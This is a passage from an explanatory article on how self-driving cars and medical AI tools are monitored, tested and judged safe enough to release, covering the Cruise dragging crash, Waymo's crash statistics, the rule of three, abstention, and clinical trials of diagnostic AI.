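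Suppose the limit is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches anything solid. At 30 miles an hour, hard braking takes about 13 metres, and the car covers another 4 metres if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The monitor can accept a path towards an object 25 metres away, but it has to brake before the gap falls to 17 metres. It applies the same rule whether the object is a cyclist or debris. Engineers can check a rule this simple far more thoroughly than a trained model.

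A monitor can miss a system's errors if it relies on the same faulty information. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly treated the woman as stationary, so a monitor that relied on the same predictions would have approved the same paths. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, didn't depend on those predictions.

Waymo describes an independent layer on its cars that checks every proposed path against traffic laws and physics-based limits, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Because this layer uses AI, it can presumably judge more complicated situations than a simple monitor, but its errors are harder to rule out. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or is wrong.

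Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that a car needs such safeguards because even the best AI models produce false outputs, and a car can't "hit refresh" after a bad one. He told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors take a risk by relying on a single end-to-end model. The point favours Waymo's own design, but it is sound, since a chatbot's user can ask again before acting on a bad answer.

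Fixed limits also cover only the dangers someone thought of. A rule against hitting solid objects wouldn't stop a car from driving into floodwater, so a monitor would need a separate rule about water. Strict limits can make a car brake needlessly.

In medicine, fixed rules can raise the urgency of a chatbot's advice without lowering it. For example, a rule could trigger emergency advice when a patient has a high carbon dioxide level during an asthma attack, whatever the model recommended. This rule would have corrected some of ChatGPT Health's errors in the asthma case, but only in the version that included the carbon dioxide measurement. Each rule also adds some false alarms.

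### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A system also needs to detect when it has left its operational design domain. A car can easily check its location against a map, but visibility is harder to check because fog degrades the cameras the car uses to detect it. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras don't, the cameras may be at fault. A car without radar or lidar lacks this cross-check, though it can still compare its cameras with each other or measure the contrast in their images.

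In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla which kinds of poor visibility FSD can detect and drive through, which make it hand control to the driver, and which it can't detect. It also asks how long each step takes. If the software needs one second to detect fog and another to issue an alert, and the driver needs two and a half seconds to respond, a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 130 metres before it starts to brake. That is too far if the driver can see only 60 metres ahead. The car should therefore start to slow down as soon as visibility begins to fall, without waiting for the driver.

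Medical software can use information about the patient to detect some cases it wasn't tested on. If developers tested a skin-cancer program only on adults, it should require the patient's age and reject a photograph of a baby. A program can also measure how much an image differs from its training data and reject the most unusual images. This fails when an unfamiliar disease looks very much like a familiar one.

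### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means declining to decide and either handing the case to a person or using a safe default. Suppose a program answers 100 medical questions and gets ten wrong. It hands the 20 answers with the lowest confidence to a doctor, and six of the ten errors are among them. Four of the 80 answers that go straight to patients are wrong, so the error rate in what patients receive directly falls from 10% to 5%.

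The doctor has to review 14 correct answers to find those six errors. If the doctor misses one of the six and wrongly changes one of the 14, six of the 100 patients still get a wrong answer. Handing over another 20 cases might catch only two more errors, because the system gave the remaining wrong answers higher confidence.

Abstention works only if errors tend to have lower confidence than correct answers. If a program that gets 10 of 100 cases wrong abstained on 20 chosen at random, it would avoid about two errors and get about eight of the remaining 80 wrong, so its error rate would still be about 10%.

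A program is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. But calibration alone isn't enough to decide which cases the program should abstain from. If the program in the example gave every answer 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help identify the ten wrong answers. Developers can often improve calibration by scaling all the confidence scores down, but if the cases stay in the same order of confidence, the same 20 go to the doctor.

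The program misses four errors because it is confident in those wrong answers. It might have learned a false pattern, or the patient might have a rare illness that resembles a common one. Lowering the confidence threshold would let more errors through, and raising it enough to catch all four might mean handing over nearly every case. The program's confidence can also stop matching its accuracy when new cases differ from the data it was developed on.

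The psychiatric triage study found that chatbots' stated confidence is an especially poor guide to their accuracy, and Wu and colleagues also warn that models can't reliably signal uncertainty. Developers can instead have a program abstain when several models disagree, but this misses errors the models share. Even a useful signal helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it, which the traffic-light trial with doctors tried to ensure.

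### Rejecting poor retinal photographs

Eye screening is an example of abstention. Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms at first, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to find the damage early. A blurred or dark photograph can hide the damage, so screening software checks the quality of each image and does not grade poor ones.

Google tried such a system in Thai clinics from late 2018. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* that it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted in the first six months. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Google later had an eye specialist review the rejected images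 first and decide whether a patient needed to travel.

Rejecting a poor image protects the patient only if someone else examines them. Suppose 1,000 people attend a screening and 100 of them have eye disease. The software rejects the images of 200 people, 30 of whom have the disease. Some overlap is likely, because cataracts and small pupils spoil photographs and are common in older patients, who may have had diabetes for longer. If the software catches 90% of the other 70 cases, it misses seven. If only half of the rejected patients see a specialist, another 15 cases go undiagnosed. A report on the software's accuracy would usually count only the seven.

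LumineticsCore, a retinal screening system that US clinics use, checks the quality of the photographs while the patient is still at the camera, so the operator can retake them or use drops to widen the pupil. If the images are still too poor, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. The share of patients who get a usable result therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the results, and the system's approval trial measured both.

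### When to send a patient to hospital

Even a well-calibrated program needs a rule for turning a probability into advice. Let p now be the chance that a patient has an emergency, M the harm from missing one, and F the harm from a false alarm. If the patient stays at home, the expected harm is pM. If the patient goes to hospital, it is (1 − p)F. The hospital is the better choice if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives:

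p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should send a patient to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

The ratio is a value judgement that depends on circumstances. A false alarm does more harm when the emergency department is full. If crowding doubles this harm (F), the 1% threshold rises to about 2%.

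A low threshold would send many people to hospital, so it is often better to get more information first. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes report thirst and nausea, and 50 of them have ketoacidosis. The group's average risk is 5%, well above the 1% threshold. If the program sends all of them to hospital, 950 make an unnecessary trip.

Now suppose the program first asks everyone to do a home ketone test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test is positive for 45 of the 50 people with ketoacidosis and for 95 of the 950 others. Anyone with a positive result has a 32% chance of ketoacidosis and should go to hospital. The 860 people with a negative result each have about a 0.6% chance, so they can stay at home.

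If a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, the five misses and 95 false alarms together do as much harm as 590 false alarms, compared with 950 if everyone goes to hospital. This holds only if people have the test at home and use it promptly. For someone who doesn't, the risk is still 5% and the advice should be to go to hospital.

### Safe fallbacks

A self-driving car's fallback is the minimal risk condition, which it can reach by stopping in its lane, pulling onto the shoulder, or driving slowly to a safer place. The right choice depends on what has gone wrong, since a car that can't detect other vehicles shouldn't cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that such a stop isn't always the least risky option.

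Driver assistance systems rely on the driver as the fallback, but the driver may not be ready to take over. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, according to Digital Trends. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active at the time.

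The medical counterpart of a minimal risk condition is referral to a clinician, with instructions on when to return. The instructions should name specific symptoms, a time limit and a place to go. For example, a patient with a negative ketone test might be told to test again in two hours, and to go to the emergency department if the result is positive or she can't keep fluids down.

These instructions can also catch errors that abstention misses, because they work even when the program is confidently wrong. In the ketone example, five people with ketoacidosis have negative tests and stay at home. If the instructions bring four of them to hospital in time, only one remains at risk. But if the program tells patients only that they probably have a stomach bug, they may assume their worsening symptoms are part of the bug and wait.

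### The Cruise crash

A fallback can cause harm if the system has misunderstood the situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Koopman reconstructed the crash from Exponent's published report and a companion report by a law firm.

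The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −4.8 | The Cruise car's predictions for the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but its software doesn't consider one |
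| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
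| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian first spent crossing its lane, because a trained model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a monitor that enforced this rule could have overridden the planner. The car could still have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane.

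After the impact, the car stayed still for only a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it responded by moving out of traffic. That response makes sense after a minor collision with another car, but here it dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a mode that gradually stopped the car.

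Exponent identified three errors that led a Cruise robotaxi to keep moving after it hit a pedestrian, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a check for broken components would not have stopped the car from moving.

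The fallback failed because it relied on the same picture of the scene, which was already missing the woman. This is a shared cause of failure, like those that β measures. The car had other evidence that something was badly wrong. A pedestrian it had been tracking vanished just before an impact, and a side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

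Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from a remote assistant before it moved again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Cruise's assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

Such a rule would leave some cars stopped in traffic, as happened on a large scale in the San Francisco blackout. But while a power cut can produce hundreds of requests at once, collisions that might involve a person are rare and seldom happen at the same time. A company could answer calls about such collisions first and have someone look at the camera images within seconds.

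## Testing whether a system is accurate enough

A driverless car or a triage program will make some errors no matter how many monitors and fallbacks engineers add. To test whether it makes few enough, developers and regulators first have to decide what to compare it with.

### Choosing a standard

The usual standard for a self-driving car is the average crash rate of all human drivers in the same area, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose these impaired drivers do 5% of a city's driving and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The city's average crash rate is then 45% higher than an unimpaired driver's. A car that crashes 20% less often than this average still crashes 16% more often than an unimpaired driver.

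A stricter test compares the system with an attentive human. Waymo compares its cars' reactions with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. But Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

Comparing a car with other drivers can also excuse behaviour that the law forbids. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active. The NTSB found that six vehicles, including the taxi, passed the bus during that stop, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A comparison with the other five could excuse the taxi, even though it broke a law that protects children.

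In medicine, a system can be judged against the best available care or against the care a patient would otherwise get. Suppose a specialist finds 95 of every 100 cases of an eye disease and a program finds 87. The program is worse for patients who would have seen the specialist, but much better for patients whom nobody would have examined. A clinic without specialists therefore can't decide whether to use the program just by comparing it with specialists.

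### The cost of waiting

Requiring a system to be nearly perfect before its release can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, used a model to compare releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of their scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* says early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

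Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and cars that are 10% safer than human drivers take over a quarter of its driving. The cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the country instead waits ten years for better cars, 10,000 more people die. The delay can make up for those deaths only if it makes the later cars safer or more popular than they would otherwise have been. That could happen if deaths caused by early cars would have turned the public against the technology.

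The average risk can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians a year, and software would kill 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but a third more pedestrians would die, and they never chose to ride in the cars.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents another objection by comparing road testing with drug trials. A company can't escape the rules for testing a cancer drug by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. The comparison is strongest when a self-driving car makes an error that a human driver wouldn't, because the victim might otherwise have been safe.

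Crash rates also leave out some harm, such as when a driverless taxi stalls and delays an ambulance, or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. And the argument for early release assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers, which takes a great deal of driving to establish.

### The rule of three

Traffic deaths are rare per mile driven. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year when RAND published *Driving to Safety* (2016), and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

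If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is below r. It has to drive far enough without a death that cars with a rate of r would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rm) to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives rm = ln 20, which is about 3. The distance is therefore:

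m ≈ 3 / r

By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), published four days after the Tempe crash, quotes RAND's estimate that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, covers it in about 16 months.

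The test is also hard for a good system to pass. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two deaths, about 580 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method that covers up to ten fatal crashes.

The required test distance depends on what counts as a failure. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, objects that RAND counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would raise the required distance by about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles, based on the website's figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes.

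ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driving systems, uses the same formula to decide how far to drive a system before release. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains two conditions. The test routes have to cover the relevant hazards, since driving a million miles on dry roads doesn't test how a car handles ice. If the car behaves dangerously during the test, the developer may have to modify it and start again, because extending the test would give an unsafe car extra chances to pass.

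The rule also applies to medical software. If a triage program catches all 300 independent emergencies in a test, its miss rate for that kind of case is probably below 1%. Ten cases reworded 30 times each don't count as 300 independent cases.

Common outcomes need far less testing than rare ones. RAND puts reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate below that. This is why Waymo's record is much more informative about injuries than about deaths.

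### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers have published several peer-reviewed comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than for human drivers, based on 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that their 2025 paper, which covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

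The company's latest figures, for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, use the same methods. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The table gives injury crashes for the main crash types, regardless of fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
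| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, allowing only for chance. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the percentages imply three instead of 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%.

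Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. The counts alone don't show whether the drivers behind were following too closely or the taxis braked when a person wouldn't have.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its taxis are more than ten times safer than the average driver. This fits the figures for serious injuries, but for injury crashes of any severity the ratio is about 5.6. Axios also describes research on more than 220 million miles as peer-reviewed, but the journals reviewed Waymo's methods and earlier papers, and Waymo has since applied those methods to new data.

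### How the human benchmark affects the result

Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate it uses for comparison is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, mainly because the human rates differ.

Part of the difference comes from an adjustment for where the taxis drive. Suppose people have eight injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3.2, which is the unadjusted benchmark. If a taxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 6.8, the average people would have with that same mix of driving. A fleet with 0.68 crashes per million miles is 90% safer by the adjusted benchmark and 79% safer by the unadjusted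 one. The adjustment is reasonable, but an error in it would change the result.

Waymo also adjusts its count of human drivers' injury crashes upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 696 crashes and the reduction to 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, which probably makes it less favourable to Waymo. But Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown when it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

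Another possible bias is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This suggests that empty taxis explain little of the reduction in injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers estimated that a reasonable person would have told the police about 64 of the cars' reported crashes. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

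The injury result is very close to Waymo's, which makes it more credible. But for all police-reportable crashes, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though that sample was small. The researchers had to judge the severity of each crash from its report, so some classifications could be wrong.

IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but without mileage these counts don't show how safe their cars were. IIHS President David Harkey says the federal data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

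Neither analysis covers every kind of driving. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and none of its cities gets appreciable snow. Analysts also note that the cars are restricted to mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). A good record there is strong evidence about those streets but weaker evidence about mountain roads in winter.

Pooling several years of driving also hides the effects of software changes. At its current rate, Waymo would have one serious-injury crash about every 23 weeks. If an update made these crashes five times as frequent, there would be only one every four or five weeks. Waymo might need months to detect the increase, and in the meantime the average over 271.3 million miles would still look excellent.

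### What the record says about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately and counts them with serious injuries. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires.

Waymo's three crashes with serious injuries or deaths put a rough limit on its death rate. If each had killed one person, Waymo's observed death rate would be about equal to the national rate, and its true rate could plausibly be 2.6 times as high. If none was fatal, its true rate is probably below the national average. The national figure includes rural roads and freeways, so the right benchmark for city streets may be quite different.

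Self-driving safety expert Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo will need to drive a billion miles before anyone knows its effect on traffic deaths. At four million miles a week, it would reach that total in about three and a half years, or sooner if the fleet grows.

Small crash counts can also make a single city's result look better than it is. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had 1.2 serious-injury crashes over Waymo's first 5.4 million miles, according to Waymo (2026), and Waymo had none. That is a 100% reduction, but human drivers would also have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, finds the overall comparison more convincing because the results are consistent across cities.

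### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimates that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

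If both figures are right, the car did much better than the modelled driver, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the comparison depends heavily on reaction time. Braking hard at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph and 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. Waymo's estimate therefore implies that the attentive driver would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did.

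It also assumes that the driver was travelling at 17 mph. Suppose the child appeared 8.9 metres ahead and the driver took one second to start braking, which would give the 14 mph impact in Waymo's model. A driver travelling at 12 mph with the same reaction time would have stopped after about 7.4 metres, before reaching the child.

There were good reasons to go slower. NHTSA says other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to Land Line's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, five vehicles were lined up at a stop sign, and a student got out of the last one and crossed in front of it. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was driven cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time.

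The car may therefore have reacted better than an attentive driver but driven faster than a careful one. It might still have done better than an average driver, who might have gone faster than 17 mph. Waymo's benchmark tests how well the car handled an emergency, but not whether it should have avoided the emergency.

### Reference standards and patient mix

Unlike a crash, which is usually obvious, a wrong diagnosis may go unnoticed. To measure a medical program's accuracy, researchers therefore need a reference standard, the best available way to find out who really has the condition. For an eye disease, this might be the judgement of several specialists using better images than the program gets.

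A flawed reference standard can make a perfect program appear inaccurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the reference has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It labels 95 ill people and 45 healthy people as having the disease. Of these 140 people, a perfect program flags only the 95 who are ill, so researchers would record a sensitivity of 68%. If a program shares the reference's mistakes, its measured accuracy could be too high.

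A program's sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a program detects 98% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. Its overall sensitivity is 92% in a hospital where 80% of cases are severe, but 76% in a screening clinic where only 20% are. Worse photographs and hurried staff can lower it further, which is why good laboratory results often don't carry over to clinics.

### The first autonomous eye test

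In 2018, LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system authorised by the FDA. It checks photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that made the system and funded the trial.

The trial took place in ordinary clinics, where staff with little training took the photographs. A separate reading centre set the reference standard with wider-angle photographs and scans of the retina. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7). It met its targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, though the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The system could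 grade images from 96.1% of patients, a much larger share than Google's software could grade in Thailand.

Later results depended on how researchers defined the disease. In a Dutch diabetes programme, van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) found that IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by one grading scheme and 68% by another. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven retinal algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. They didn't say which result belonged to which product, but the range shows that it is risky to assume one program's trial result applies to another program or population.

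A less accurate test can help more patients if more of them take it. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate AI eye exam or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone offered the AI exam completed it, while 22% of the others had an eye exam within six months. If 100 patients had the disease, a test with 87% sensitivity that reached all of them would find 87, whereas a perfect exam that reached 22% of them would find 22. The diagnosed patients would still need to get treatment.

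### AI and doctors in virtual urgent care

Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, runs a virtual urgent care service with software from K Health. The software questions patients by chat and suggests a diagnosis and treatment before they see a doctor by video. In a study funded by K Health, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the software's suggestions with the doctors' final decisions in 461 visits from the summer of 2024.

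Experienced physicians who reviewed the cases rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions as potentially harmful.

This is more realistic than a test with invented patients, but it doesn't show that the software could replace the doctors. The study included only visits in which the software was confident enough to make a recommendation, and only a few kinds of complaint, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software. They also relied on medical records, so if a doctor noticed something on video but didn't write it down, a good decision could look like a mistake.

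Nobody knows whether the doctors had looked at the software's suggestions. The study therefore can't show how much the suggestions helped the doctors or what happened to patients afterwards.

### The Penda Health studies

Two studies in Kenya tested whether AI advice improves care for real patients. Penda Health runs primary care clinics around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see many patients on their own. Its AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI language model to check the officers' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. These consultations were in person, but the tool could work in much the same way in a video clinic.

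*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. OpenAI partnered with Penda on the study.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

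After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result, as an example with two imaginary clinics shows.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
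| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic but seems to increase them overall, because more of its patients are at the clinic where people are sicker. Patients in the Kenyan clinics were also split unevenly between the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

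The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. If the tool really cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of this size would miss the difference more than half the time. The trial lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which could affect the result because the groups differed by only a few failures. There were 14 deaths or hospitalisations in the AI group and 17 in the other, too few to show whether the tool affects them. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to study outcomes this rare.

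Expert reviewers did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, which agrees with the earlier study. But in both studies the experts judged written records, and a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can improve the records more than the care. The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, which might explain part of the gap between good advice and patients' results.

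Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Even if she is right, the infant might have seemed fine for the next 14 days.

Three of the trial's researchers work at Penda. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research supported the University of Birmingham experts who carried out the trial, according to the university's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

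### Simulations and written cases

Developers simulate rare events, such as a child running in front of a car, because these happen too seldom on real roads to test the car thoroughly. A simulator can repeat one crossing with hundreds of different speeds, distances and levels of light. If the simulated car hits the child in any of these runs, engineers have found a possible fault without endangering anyone. But a car that avoids the child every time could still hit one in conditions the engineers didn't simulate.

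*TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated tests of the planner from Autoware, an open-source driving system, in realistic random traffic. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulation gave it perfect information about nearby objects and traffic lights, so the tests could reveal planning errors but not detection errors, such as missing a cyclist. The accuracy of the crash rate also depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

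Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software can avoid deadly human mistakes. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the test can't measure how often the software might cause new ones.

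Written medical cases have similar strengths and limits. Every program gets the same facts, so researchers can compare versions and repeat a dangerous case to check whether an update has fixed the error. But as in the chatbot studies, the error rate depends on which cases researchers choose, and a written case can't show what a patient would leave out or do next.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* argues that the decisive test for patient-facing diagnostic AI is how it performs in real triage. Researchers could start with a trial in which a nurse independently assesses every patient before anyone acts on the program's advice. This would test the program on real descriptions of symptoms while protecting patients from its errors. But it couldn't show what patients would do if they had only the program's advice.

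## Deciding where and how far to release a system

Testing can give an error rate, but someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and for which streets or patients. Developers often set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How a safety case works

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has required a safety case since its first edition in 2020. In it, the developer starts with a broad claim and splits it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. The developer must also look for reasons each claim might be false.

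Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on streets with a 25 mph limit and claims that they won't hit pedestrians who step into the road. On a wet road, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed. The company therefore has to show that its cars detect pedestrians from more than 21 metres away, brake this well in the rain, and keep to the limit.

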